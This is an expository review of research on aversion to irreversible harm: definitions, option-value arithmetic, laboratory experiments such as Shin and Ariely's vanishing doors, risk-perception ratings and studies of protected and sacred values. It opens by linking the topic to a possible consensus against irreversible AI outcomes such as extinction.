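# Aversion to Irreversible Harm in Moral Psychology and Across Cultures

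## What irreversibility means and how an aversion to it could be detected

Irreversibility aversion is the tendency to judge a harm or choice worse because nobody can undo it, even after accounting for the size of the harm and the value of waiting for information. This tendency is relevant to the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). People disagree about what a good future with advanced AI would look like, and they are unlikely to agree soon. But if people everywhere are averse to irreversible harm, those with rival moral outlooks might still agree to rule out AI outcomes that nobody could reverse, of which human extinction is the clearest example. Political philosophers call this an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same rule for different moral reasons. One person might oppose extinction because future people would miss out on happiness, and another because no generation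 has the right to end what it inherited, but both could sign a treaty to prevent it.

Whether common intuitions could support such a rule is largely an empirical matter, and it depends on three questions. Does the intuition exist, once we rule out other explanations for people's answers? Do people in different cultures share it? Do all those who have it apply it to the same outcomes? The third question matters because two people who both abhor irreversible harm agree on little if one is thinking of a lost language and the other of a lost species.

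### When a harm counts as irreversible

A workable definition of irreversible harm is a loss that nobody can undo later, or that would take a prohibitive amount of time, energy or money to undo. Taken literally, "irreversible" covers everything that happens, because time runs one way. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gave the example of someone who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working and can never get those hours back. That meaning is too broad to be useful, but a definition can also be too narrow. Pols and Romijn (2013) pointed out in *Irreversible Social Change* that almost nothing is irreversible if one assumes unlimited time, energy and money.

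That still leaves open whose cost it is and how long "later" lasts. Pols and Romijn define irreversibility relative to a party, which may be one person or all of humanity. A change is irreversible for a party if its effects will probably last that party's lifetime or longer, if the party has no means of undoing them and cannot acquire any, and if the change destroys something the party has reason to think irreplaceable. Creating something, such as nuclear waste, can also qualify. Their main case is the Tanzanian government's practice of leasing land to foreign investors for 99 years. Such a decision may be reversible for the country but is final for the smallholders who farmed the land. Pols and Romijn call a change universally irreversible if nobody can reverse it, as when the last speaker of a language dies. So a minister and a farmer could be equally averse to permanent harm and still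 disagree about whether a lease causes it.

Scientists do not agree on what irreversibility means. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 articles that made substantive use of one of the two concepts and found that 74.7% gave no definition. Where they could tell what was meant, they found two senses. One is relative, meaning that a change is irreversible within some period that matters to humans, though perhaps not beyond it. The other is terminal, meaning that no return is possible, as with extinction. Even careful definitions of the relative kind differ. The fifth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, defined a change as irreversible if natural recovery took substantially longer than the change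 had taken. The sixth report instead compared recovery with "the time scale of interest". If that time scale is a century, damage that takes ten years to do and fifty to heal could be irreversible under the older definition but reversible under the newer one.

A further difficulty for anyone writing a questionnaire is that the word "irreversible" can imply a judgment. In thermodynamics it neutrally describes a physical process. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguished this sense from a medical and an economic one, and asked whether each only describes or also evaluates. Buhr and colleagues concluded that in environmental research the word now does both, which makes it what philosophers call a thick concept, like "cruel". Among 319 further articles that used the vocabulary only in passing, 38.1% contained a warning. Asking respondents whether an "irreversible change"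 would be bad therefore gives them part of the answer. It would be safer to describe the permanence in plain words and to include some permanent changes that people welcome, such as schooling, which Pols and Romijn mention.

### Lost options and unique losses

Sunstein addressed the confusion by asking what people who complain of irreversibility are worried about. On his account, there are two separate worries, and they call for different responses.

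Sunstein uses climate change to illustrate the worry about lost options. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, and nobody knows exactly how much damage a given rise in temperature will do. If a government cuts emissions early, it can still hold warming down cheaply if the damage turns out to be severe, but if it waits for certainty, doing so may be impossible or very expensive. The gain from keeping a choice open until one knows more is called option value. The judge Richard Posner, whom Sunstein quotes, compared early cuts to buying an option, as an investor might pay today for the right to buy a share at a fixed price in six months.

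Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, had already made this reasoning into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Precaution means acting against a possible harm before there is proof that it will occur. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, people support the idea partly because they are dissatisfied with past decisions in which officials disregarded early warnings, and they demand that uncertainty not excuse inaction. Sunstein's more specific rule is that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or how likely it is, they should pay something now for the ability to prevent it later. How much they should pay depends on the case, and Sunstein warned that every option in a decision can carry a risk of irreversible harm. Governments had by then put the phrase "serious or irreversible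 damage" into the Rio Declaration of 1992, but the phrase does not specify how much to spend on preventing such damage.

The other worry is about incommensurable loss, the loss of something that people think no amount of another good can make up for. Sunstein's example is the extinction of a species. People who mourn a lost species of tiger mean that something unique is gone, not only that the loss is large and would be expensive to compensate. Pols and Romijn borrow a simple example to distinguish compensating from replacing. Bread may compensate a person for a missing glass of water, but it is no substitute for water.

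Sunstein added that incommensurable does not mean infinitely valuable. People will pay only so much to protect an endangered animal, and they take some precautions for their children but not others. Calling a loss incommensurable is therefore a weaker claim than calling something a protected value, which a person says nobody may trade for other goods, whatever the benefit. A sacred value is a protected value that a whole community holds, and exchanging it for money or comfort provokes outrage. Someone who thinks the tiger is irreplaceable may still allow a hospital to be built in its last forest, but someone who holds the tiger as a protected value would refuse regardless of the building's purpose.

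The same loss can raise both worries, that an option is gone and that something unique is gone. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) describes a wild relative of corn that botanists had found in a remote part of Mexico, on land due for development. Ordinary corn must be sown every year, but the wild plant grows back by itself. Preparing and seeding a hectare cost about $150, and the United States planted some 28 million hectares, so a successful hybrid might have saved around $4 billion a year, a figure Fisher and Krutilla called highly conjectural. Their example presents extinction as a lost option, whereas Sunstein used extinction to illustrate uniqueness. A person may oppose an extinction because the species could prove useful or because they value the species itself, and an observer cannot infer which from the opposition alone.

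The distinction still matters in practice. Option value can be expressed as a number, and it disappears once botanists know everything useful about a plant, because there is nothing more to learn by waiting. A sense that the plant is irreplaceable does not depend on what is left to learn, though Sunstein conceded that it offers only a way of thinking about the decision and no particular policy. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) later applied both conceptions to public health, including the overuse of antibiotics.

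### What waiting is worth

In the 1970s, economists worked out the arithmetic of option value, which shows how cautious a person can be without any special dislike of irreversibility. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve wild land or develop it when development is final and the benefits of preservation are uncertain. Claude Henry published the same idea that year in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*.

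Suppose the owner of a forest can either log it or preserve it. Logging yields 20, and the forest never comes back. Preserving it yields 30 if the forest holds something valuable and 0 if it doesn't, with equal chances. The owner can also wait, at no cost, until a survey reveals which kind of forest it is.

| | Forest proves valuable | Forest proves worthless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
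| Preserve for good | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Wait, then choose | 30 | 20 | 25 |

An owner who has to commit today should log, since 20 beats 15. An owner who can wait will preserve the forest if the news is good and log it if the news is bad, which gives 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25. Waiting is worth 25 − 20 = 5. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gave the general form. If *P* is the payoff from preserving, *D* the payoff from developing and *E* the average over what might turn out to be true, then

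$$\text{option value} = E[\max(P, D)] - \max(E[P], E[D])$$

The value of information is how much better a person does, on average, by choosing after the news arrives than by making the choice with the best average outcome beforehand. If the information is free, this value can never be negative, because the person can always do what they would have done without it.

The owner would pay up to 5 to wait even without disliking risk, because the calculation uses only averages. Economists also have an older concept called option value, which does depend on risk aversion and can be negative, so Arrow and Fisher first called theirs "quasi-option value". Waiting has value only if there is something to learn. If no survey is coming, it is worth nothing, and the owner is back to choosing between 20 and 15. The decision also depends on the cost of delay. If a season's wait costs 3 in lost income, the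 owner should still wait, for a net 22, but if it costs 6, the owner should log.

In the table, waiting beats preserving the forest for good, by 25 to 15, and in half of all cases the owner who waits later fells the trees. The forest model in *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has the same result whenever the low value of preservation is less than the value of development. Option value is therefore an argument for delay. Anyone who wants a permanent ban on some outcome needs a different argument, or a reason to think that new information will never justify allowing it.

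The size of option value varies greatly in practice. The OECD chapter describes a survey by Corrigan and colleagues of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. The compensation respondents wanted for committing at once, rather than waiting a year to learn more, was over 75% of their average willingness to pay. By contrast, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified more conservation of forests in Costa Rica, but that option value mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forests are worth to people abroad. The theory is also simplest for all-or-nothing choices. When an owner can log any share of the forest and benefits do not rise in a straight line, expecting to learn more does not always favour more caution. Researchers have no standard allowance for option value to subtract from people's answers, so they have to work one out for each study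 or remove the chance to learn.

### Telling aversion apart from its neighbours

A preference for waiting, then, is not by itself evidence of an aversion to irreversibility. In the laboratory study *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, subjects chose a portfolio first and made an investment decision later. When they expected more information before the later decision, they took a less irreversible position at the start, as Henry's theory predicts. A calculating agent with no feelings about permanence would have shown the same preference for flexibility.

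Two kinds of behaviour would be stronger evidence of an aversion to irreversibility. The first is giving up more to postpone logging than the information gained by waiting is worth. If that information is worth 5, an owner who gives up 8 has given up 3 more than it is worth. Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain this, because logging now is the safe choice and a cautious owner would give up less than 5 to wait. The second is refusing to log even when no survey will ever come. The owner then gives up a certain 20 for a gamble worth 15 on average, and option value cannot explain the refusal because there is nothing to learn by waiting.

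Neither test is conclusive. Subjects may not believe the experimenter's figures. Someone who privately thinks the forest is worth 60 is responding to the size of the loss, and someone who suspects that a survey will become available after all is responding to option value. Subjects may also be reacting to uniqueness rather than permanence. Sunstein observes that a destroyed refrigerator is destroyed forever, just as a dead animal is dead forever. Few people would grieve over the refrigerator, presumably because it can be replaced. If people mind permanence only when the thing lost is one of a kind, their intuition is narrower than the phrase "irreversible harm" suggests.

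People do not dislike choices merely because they are irreversible. Sunstein gives the example of Ulysses, who gave up his freedom to steer towards the Sirens, and treats a constitution as the same kind of commitment by a whole society. A rule that permanently ruled out certain outcomes of AI would be another such commitment, and its supporters would want it because it would be hard to undo.

The most obvious rival explanation is severity, the size of a harm. A permanent harm is usually larger than a temporary one because it lasts longer, so only the aversion that remains when total damage is equal counts as aversion to irreversibility. Sunstein treats much of what people say about irreversibility as a remark about severity. For example, pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people ill, and no special principle is needed to see why. Losing a wisdom tooth is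 also irreversible, but hardly anyone minds. Severity is especially hard to rule out in extinction aversion, the judgment that human extinction is very bad and should be prevented, which in its stronger form holds that extinction is far worse than a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Extinction is about as final and as large as a harm can be, so researchers cannot tell from this judgment alone whether people are responding to its finality or its size.

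Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, whether or not the loss can be recovered. Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by inaction over equal or smaller harm caused by action, so it concerns how a harm comes about, not how long it lasts. Status quo bias is a preference for the present state of affairs because it is already in place.

This last bias is the hardest to separate from irreversibility aversion, since both usually lead people to leave things alone. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, even describes his own principle as paying a premium to "freeze the status quo" while information comes in. The two are easier to distinguish when leaving things alone causes the permanent damage. Suppose a decades-old dam is slowly killing off the only population of a fish, and engineers could open it now and close it again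 later. Omission bias and status quo bias would both lead people to keep the dam shut. If someone wants it opened, but would not want it opened to prevent an equally large harm from which the river could recover, neither bias explains the difference.

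## Experiments and risk ratings that isolate whether harm can be undone

### Paying to save a species

Researchers can look for an aversion to irreversible harm by asking people how much they would pay to prevent a loss and varying whether the decision is final. Isik (2006), in *An experimental analysis of impacts of uncertainty and irreversibility on willingness-to-pay*, did this with an endangered species, and also examined uncertainty about how much the environmental improvement was worth. Irreversibility, this uncertainty, and people's attitudes to risk all had a statistically significant influence on what people would pay.

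People evidently notice when a decision is final, but option value alone could explain that. Suppose a species of frog will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing to a donor, with equal chances, and she will learn which in a year. If the frog can survive until then, she can wait and pay 40 to rescue it only if it proves valuable, which is worth 0.5 × (100 − 40) = 30 to her on average. A rescue today is worth 50 on average, so she will pay at most 20 for it, which leaves her the same 30. If the frog will be extinct by next year, waiting is worth nothing, and she will pay up to 50 today. Her limit rises from 20 to 50 purely because extinction would remove the chance to decide after learning the frog's value. She would have to offer more than 50 to show an aversion to irreversibility itself.

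The finality of the payment, by contrast, lowers her offer. If the charity promised to refund her should the frog prove worthless, she could safely offer almost 100 today. An experiment on irreversibility can therefore raise or lower people's offers, depending on whether it is the loss or the payment that cannot be undone.

People usually demand more to part with something than they would pay to get it. *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* reports laboratory experiments in which this gap generally grew with uncertainty. The experimenters set the value of the goods, which rules out sentimental attachment as the explanation. When the uncertainty was about a good's value, an option to re-contract narrowed the gap. Some of the reluctance to trade thus seems to come from not knowing what a thing is worth and being unable to revise the trade later.

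### Waiting before an irreversible investment

Investment experiments have the advantage that the researcher can calculate exactly how long a subject should wait. Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009), in *Learning to wait*, had subjects watch the value *V* of an investment fluctuate at random and decide when to buy it for a fixed cost *C*. Buying was final and paid *V* − *C*. Waiting might bring a better price, but the opportunity could expire at any moment. The best policy is to buy when the value first reaches

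$$V^* = (1 + w^*)\,C$$

where *w\** is the premium for waiting. It depends on how fast the value tends to rise, how much it fluctuates and how likely the opportunity is to expire. If the cost is 10 and the premium is 0.5, for instance, a subject should hold out for 15, even though buying at 11 would already make a profit.

Someone who disliked irreversible decisions for their own sake would wait for a value above *V\**. On average, these subjects did not wait that long. They bought at values close to the optimum when the correct premium was low, and too early when it was medium or high. But they waited longer in the treatments where waiting longer was optimal, and by the last 20 periods they were approaching the optimum.

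This is evidence against a general reluctance to take actions that cannot be undone, at least with small sums of money. But waiting also carried an irreversible risk, because an expired opportunity never came back. In *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, the working paper on the same experiment, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson looked at how the 69 subjects learned over 80 periods each. Subjects reacted reliably after buying too early. Their reactions to missing an opportunity were stronger on average but varied much more from person to person. Some who bought early may have been more afraid of permanently losing the chance than of committing themselves.

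### Doors that disappear

Shin and Ariely (2004) directly studied that fear of losing a chance in *Keeping Doors Open*. In their first experiment, 157 people played a computer game with three doors and 100 clicks. Clicking a door opened a room, and each click inside the room paid a random amount that averaged 3 cents. For some players, all three doors stayed open throughout. For the others, every click shrank the two doors they were not using by a fifteenth of their original width, and a door ignored for 15 clicks vanished for the rest of the game. One click on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

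All three rooms paid the same on average, so the most profitable plan was to pick one and stay there. Players whose doors could vanish switched rooms an average of 16.70 times, compared with 7.47 times for players whose doors stayed open. They lost 14% of their possible earnings by switching, while the other group lost 8%.

The players did not know at the start that the rooms were equally good, so some of their switching could have been a sensible search for information. A second experiment, with 105 people, tested that explanation by giving some players 50 practice clicks first and telling others that the three rooms had identical averages. Both kinds of information reduced switching a little, but the threat of disappearance had much the same effect regardless. Players facing the threat were also more likely to leave a room, sample another once and go straight back, which used three clicks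 for one new observation. In a third experiment, with 86 people, Shin and Ariely made the cost of switching more obvious by charging some players 3 cents on top of the lost click. Players with vanishing doors still switched 13.26 times on average, compared with 5.36 for players whose doors stayed available.

So people gave up more to keep an option than the information could have been worth to them, which is one sign of irreversibility aversion. The fourth experiment complicates that interpretation. Shin and Ariely let some of the 91 players press a button to bring back a vanished door, for 0, 6 or 30 cents. When this was free, losing a door was completely reversible.

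| What happened to neglected doors | Average number of room switches |
|---|---|
| They stayed open | 6.06 |
| They vanished for good | 12.76 |
| They vanished, but players could restore them free | 10.38 |
| They vanished, but players could restore them for 6 cents | 13.00 |
| They vanished, but players could restore them for 30 cents | 12.12 |

Players who could restore a door for free switched significantly more than players whose doors stayed open, even though both groups had the same options. Those who could restore doors did not switch significantly less than players who lost doors permanently. Shin and Ariely concluded that people were avoiding the unpleasantness of seeing an option disappear, more than trying to preserve future flexibility. If that is right, the players were mostly averse to loss itself, whether or not it could be undone.

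With 91 people spread over five conditions, or about 18 in each, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect of permanence. Taken at face value, the averages imply that free restoration removed about a third of the extra switching, and a larger experiment might confirm that reduction. Still, this is a rare case in which researchers changed only whether a loss was reversible, and most of the extra switching remained.

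### Choices people can take back

In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) tested whether being able to reverse a choice affects how satisfied people are with it. They taught 64 Harvard students to take and print photographs, and each student kept one of two prints and gave up the other. Some could swap the prints within a few days, while for others the choice was final. Over the following days, students whose choice was final came to prefer the print they had kept more strongly than did students who could still swap. The effect size was *r* = .45, on a scale where 0 is no effect and researchers usually call .5 large, though the comparison rested on about 25 people. Other students who were asked to predict their feelings expected no difference.

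Students who knew that their choice was final may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second study, with art posters, in which students picked a poster before learning whether they could exchange it. The same pattern appeared fifteen minutes later (*r* = .37). They argue that people change what they can and accept the rest, so the chance to exchange a poster keeps them looking for its faults.

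Gilbert and Ebert then described both versions of the poster study to 89 other students and asked which they would rather take part in. Most (66.3%) preferred the version that allowed exchanges, even though it had left people less satisfied. The right to exchange was free, so its option value is enough to explain this preference, which is often what people have in mind when they say that everyone dislikes irreversible decisions. The studies do establish that people overlook how well they adapt to permanent outcomes, which might lead them to overestimate how bad a permanent injury would be. This oversight could hardly lead them to overestimate how bad death is, because a dead person cannot adapt.

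A larger experiment found no effect of permanence. In *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023), people imagined moving to a new state and deciding whether to register as organ donors. The form had "yes" selected in advance, or "no", or neither. People tend to leave defaults alone, and a reluctance to make permanent changes could be one reason. The researchers told half of the 954 participants that consent would last only three years, after which they would have to reconfirm it. The default had the same influence either way. The manipulation was weak, however, because the other half received no information about how long consent lasted. They may have assumed that they could change their minds at any time, in which case neither group thought it was making a permanent choice.

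### Moral dilemmas about different harms

The experiments with doors, prints and posters involve no harm to anyone else, so they can't show whether people consider an irreversible harm morally worse. Trolley problems do involve harm to others. In the bystander version, someone can divert a runaway trolley from a group of people towards a single person. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the group is to push someone into the trolley's path. The harm is usually death, but *Your Money or Your Life* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2013) compared judgments when it was death, injury, or an economic or emotional loss. The study used both versions in two settings, a trolley and a sauna, so that the results would not depend on a single unusual story.

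This design can show whether a moral principle that people apply to killing also covers lesser harms, but it is much less suited to isolating permanence. Unlike a loss of money, which can be repaid, a death cannot be reversed, but it is also far worse and a different kind of harm. If someone would let one stranger lose $100 to save five others from each losing the same amount, but would not let one die to save five, the finality of death is only one of several possible reasons. Comparing a permanent injury with a temporary one would keep the kind of harm constant, but the permanent injury would still be more severe.

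### The dread factor

In a much larger body of research, people rate hazards rather than choose between outcomes. Its founding study is *How Safe is Safe Enough?* (1978), by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues. They wanted to know why some technologies frighten people more than their death tolls would suggest, as nuclear power does compared with cars. Their approach, the psychometric paradigm, starts from the assumption that people care about more than the probability of harm.

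Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans whom they recruited online in 2013. Each participant rated 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on nine seven-point scales. The scales asked

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily;
- whether death or injury is immediate or delayed;
- how well the people exposed understand the risk;
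- how well science understands it;
- whether skill or care can prevent harm;
- whether the risk is new or familiar;
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers;
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread;
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

The researchers averaged the ratings for each hazard and checked which scales rose and fell together. For example, hazards rated as able to kill many people at once also tended to score high on gut-level dread and on the likelihood of death (both correlations were .68). Factor analysis, a statistical technique, replaces such overlapping scales with a few underlying dimensions, and two were enough in both the original study and the repeat. The first, unknown risk, covers hazards that are new, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. The second is dread, which was high in the 2013 ratings for hazards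 that people rated as uncontrollable, catastrophic, involuntary, likely to kill and dreaded at a gut level.

The general pattern held up well over 35 years. Participants ranked the 30 hazards by risk in nearly the same order as in 1978 (a rank correlation of .83), and the two dimensions accounted for 84% of the variation in the nine scales. Dread alone accounted for 37%, up from 21%. The two dimensions also explained about 60% of the differences in how risky the hazards seemed, and hazards that inspired more dread also seemed riskier. Fox-Glassman and Weber warned that both samples were too small to compare the two years exactly.

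People most dread hazards that are catastrophic and deadly, but their dread ratings don't directly measure aversion to irreversible harm. None of the nine scales measures whether the harm could be undone. The closest covers how likely a mishap is to be fatal, and the ratings on it suggest that finality is not what drives dread. Participants thought a motorcycle accident about as likely to be fatal as an airline accident (5.14 and 5.57 out of 7), yet they gave motorcycles 2.83 for dread and airliners 4.49. Smoking scored 5.08 for fatality and only 2.69 for dread, although a death from lung cancer is no more reversible than one in a plane crash. Airliners stand out in these ratings because a crash kills many people at once and passengers can do little to save themselves.

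### Rating reversibility separately

*Characterizing Perception of Ecological Risk* (McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic, 1995) measured reversibility on its own scale, asking participants to judge how far natural environments could return to their condition before the event. The researchers first asked four focus groups, which included environmental managers, activists, academics and a high-school English class, what makes something risky for nature. They used the answers to draw up 65 items, ranging from nuclear war and acid rain to golf courses, television and capitalism, and 30 characteristics on which to rate them. The 68 participants, all students at the University of British Columbia, took two to three hours to complete the questionnaire.

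In the ratings McDaniels and colleagues analyzed, reversibility was part of a dimension they called "impact on species" rather than a separate concern. This was the most important of five dimensions and accounted for just under 56% of the variation in the ratings.

| Scale | Loading on "impact on species" |
|---|---|
| Loss of animal or plant species | .84 |
| Infringement of the rights of other species | .80 |
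| Suffering of animals and plants | .77 |
| Destructiveness | .73 |
| Reversibility | −.72 |
| Nature's ability to adapt | −.72 |
| Duration of the impact | .71 |

The minus sign means that the more reversible a hazard seemed, the lower it scored on this dimension. The students generally rated the items they considered irreversible as destructive, long-lasting and fatal to whole species. Because destructiveness reflects severity and species loss reflects uniqueness, the ratings mix permanence with the two main alternative explanations. This overlap may be real, since the worst damage to nature does tend to last, or students who thought something was bad may have rated it worse on every scale. The data cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

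Impact on species correlated moderately with the overall risk students saw in an item (*r* = .58). Five individual scales, but not reversibility, had correlations of .90 or more with overall risk: destructiveness, certainty, negative emotion, acceptability and whether the item was good or bad in general.

The ratings of particular items also fit poorly with the idea that people react to irreversibility itself. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students gave the loss of animal species 2.53 for overall risk, second only to nuclear war at 2.69. Meteors colliding with Earth got 0.89, about the same as dams and hunting. Yet as McDaniels and colleagues pointed out, the impact thought to have killed the dinosaurs is also believed to have wiped out half of all species then alive. They considered whether people discount meteors because impacts are rare, but floods and droughts are more common and did not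 rate very high either. The students seem to have been more concerned about harm people do to nature than about natural events, even when the result would be equally permanent.

In the focus groups, people spoke of sadness, anger and disgust, and some were close to tears. Nobody spoke of fear for themselves, which is central to research on risks to human health. McDaniels and colleagues therefore replaced the usual dread scale with one for negative emotion. Sadness is what one would expect if, as Sunstein suggested, people thought of a vanished species as unique, but people can also be sad about damage that will heal.

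### Separating permanence from severity and uniqueness

Few studies appear to have directly tested whether permanence makes a harm morally worse, partly because such tests are hard to design. Equalising the total damage, an obvious approach, can also change how the harm is distributed. Suppose a chemical leak blinds either 40 people for a year each or one person for the remaining 40 years of their life. Both outcomes total 40 years of blindness, and only the second is permanent, but it also puts the whole burden on one person. Someone who judged it worse might be objecting to that rather than to its permanence.

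A better experiment would keep the damage identical and vary only whether anyone could have undone it. For example, participants could read about a lake that pollution will leave lifeless for the next 50 years. In one version no treatment exists, and in the other a treatment exists but the region will spend the money on something else. If people judge the pollution worse when no treatment exists, neither severity nor duration can be the reason. The experimenter would have to make sure participants believed that the region would never fund the treatment, because otherwise they might be valuing the chance that the lake would be restored, which is option value again. The experimenter would also have to ask about the pollution and the region's spending separately, so that anger at the region did not distort judgments of the pollution.

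Experiments need to test uniqueness separately. The experimenter could tell half the participants that there are a hundred lakes like this one and the other half that it is the only one of its kind.

| | A treatment exists | No treatment exists |
|---|---|---|
| One of a hundred similar lakes | Replaceable and reversible | Replaceable but irreversible |
| The only lake of its kind | Unique but reversible | Unique and irreversible |

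People averse to irreversibility itself would judge the right-hand column worse in both rows, while people who mind only the permanent loss of unique things would judge it worse only in the bottom row. Shin and Ariely's game belongs in the top row because money from one room could always replace money from another. The rooms paid the same on average in the first three experiments, and their averages ranged from 2.5 to 3.5 cents in the fourth. Free restoration made little difference in this game, but the experiments didn't test how people would respond to losses in the bottom row, such as an extinct species or a lost language.

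## Protected and sacred values in the laboratory and in the field

For decades, psychologists have asked people whether any benefit could justify the extinction of a species, the felling of a forest or the loss of a language. Many people say that none could, which makes the species, forest or language a protected value for them. Psychologists have less often asked how much worse a loss is when it is final.

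Researchers first ran into these refusals when they surveyed the public to put prices on things nobody sells. *Attending to Moral Values*, by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, describes the results as incoherent. Respondents would apparently pay no more to save all the lakes in Ontario than to save one, and some said that no amount of money would make up for losing a natural place. Even a few answers of this second kind can ruin a cost-benefit calculation. As Baron and Leshner (2000) pointed out in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, if nine people value a forest at $100 each and a tenth insists that its value is infinite, the average is infinite.

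### How researchers identify a protected value

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, set out the theory that most later studies test. The usual procedure is to describe an action, such as cutting down old-growth forest, and offer three responses:

- I do not oppose it.
- It is acceptable if the benefits are great enough.
- It is unacceptable, however great the benefits.

Only people who choose the last response count as having a protected value.

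Baron and Spranca explain a protected value as a rule about actions, not an estimate of how bad an outcome would be. Several predictions follow. Felling one acre breaks the rule "do not fell ancient forest" as surely as felling five, so people who hold the rule should care little about the amount of damage, which psychologists call quantity insensitivity. They should also care about their own part in the act even when it changes nothing. Baron and Leshner mention people who think it wrong to buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase affects neither the share price nor anyone else's behaviour. People should see the rule as a moral obligation rather than a preference and get angry when someone proposes a trade. They should also deny that there is any trade to make, perhaps by insisting that the loggers could easily find other work. In five experiments, Baron and Spranca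 found that each of these tendencies was associated with refusal to trade.

People who refuse to trade may simply feel more strongly than others. To examine this, Lim and Baron asked students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States to judge 20 actions. For each action, the researchers compared students who opposed it absolutely with students who opposed it unless the benefits were great enough.

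| Statement about the action | Agreement among students who would accept a great enough benefit | Agreement among students who would accept none |
|---|---|---|
| Owning an investment in a company or government that does it is wrong | 51% | 84% |
| It would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved of it | 62% | 87% |
| People have an obligation to try to stop it | 58% | 83% |
| Anyone who claims it is necessary is acting out of self-interest | 60% | 85% |
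| It is worse if twice as many people do it | 50% | 36% |

Strong feelings could explain most of these differences, but not the last one. The students with protected values were more opposed to the action, yet fewer of them thought that doubling the number of offenders would make things worse, which makes sense if they were applying a rule.

### Final losses and forbidden acts

Protected values overlap with aversion to irreversible harm, but they are not simply an extreme form of it. When Baron and Leshner interviewed 50 students in Philadelphia about 13 actions, 58% said that no benefit could justify cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest. But only 36% said the same about a dam that threatened many fish with extinction, which is permanent, while 90% refused to let a company dump its trash in a local river, which could be cleaned up.

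In a later experiment in the same series, 52 people online imagined being president and considered ten cuts to government programmes. Several of the cuts involved losses that are both unique and final. The experiment used a looser definition of a protected value.

| Programme | Participants who protected it |
|---|---|
| Enforcing laws against fishing that kills dolphins painfully | 71% |
| Enforcing laws against sweatshops | 64% |
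| Preventing the loss of endangered species | 61% |
| Recording Native American languages before they vanish | 54% |
| Preventing the decay of original national documents | 48% |
| Preventing the decay of paintings in the National Gallery | 43% |

Permanence and uniqueness do not seem to be what makes people refuse, since the languages and paintings did not come near the top. A later government could resume enforcing sweatshop laws, although that would not undo the harm to workers in the meantime. People seem to refuse most firmly when they can picture someone doing wrong. This fits Baron's (1997) observation, in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, that people value a thing differently depending on whether humans or nature reduced it. Similarly, McDaniels and colleagues' students worried far more about species loss than about meteors.

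A protected value can even lead someone to accept a greater irreversible loss. *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) helped establish a standard scenario in which a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening the dam for a month each year would save them but wipe out two other species downstream, so opening it would minimise extinctions. In three experiments, Ritov and Baron found that protected values were associated with omission bias, the preference for harm caused by not acting over harm caused by acting. Some people would let all 20 species die out rather than open the dam if opening it would wipe out even one other species.

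That result may depend on how researchers put the question. In 2004, Tanner and Medin found no omission bias among people with protected values, whose values were more closely associated with a duty to act than with a ban on acting. Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, then gave 74 undergraduates the dam problem and two similar dilemmas in one of two formats. In the dam problem, half named the largest number of extinctions at which they would still open the dam. The others said yes or no to opening it at each of five numbers of extinctions (2, 6, 10, 14 and 18).

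Students who had to come up with a number accepted fewer deaths the more protected values they held (*r* = −.57). Among students who worked through the series, those with more protected values accepted more deaths to prevent the larger loss (*r* = .38). Bartels and Medin suggest that the open question focuses people on whether to act at all, while the series implies that some trade is reasonable and leads them to weigh the harms. They compare this to selling a family heirloom. Its owner may refuse to sell at any price but, after deciding to sell, may hold out for the best price out of the same respect for the heirloom. The opposite directions of the correlations are striking, but with only 37 students per format, the size of each is uncertain.

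The difference would matter for a shared rule against extinction. People who only refuse to cause an extinction might be satisfied with a ban on dangerous projects. People who feel a duty to prevent one might also demand expensive or risky countermeasures, which the first group could find unacceptable.

### Trading a life for money or for another life

According to Fiske and Tetlock's *Taboo Trade-offs*, people find it insulting even to be asked to put a price on their children, their loyalty to their country or an act of friendship. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one such as money, whereas a tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another.

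Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, found that taboo trade-offs provoked outrage. In one scenario, which Iliev and colleagues describe, a hospital administrator can either save a boy's life or save the hospital $1 million. Participants disliked the administrator who chose the money, and disliked him even more if he decided slowly and with difficulty. They apparently thought that a decent person would not need to think about it. Participants who had evaluated such trades were also more willing to sign up for organ donation later, apparently because considering the trades had left them feeling tainted. Tetlock and colleagues call this effect moral cleansing.

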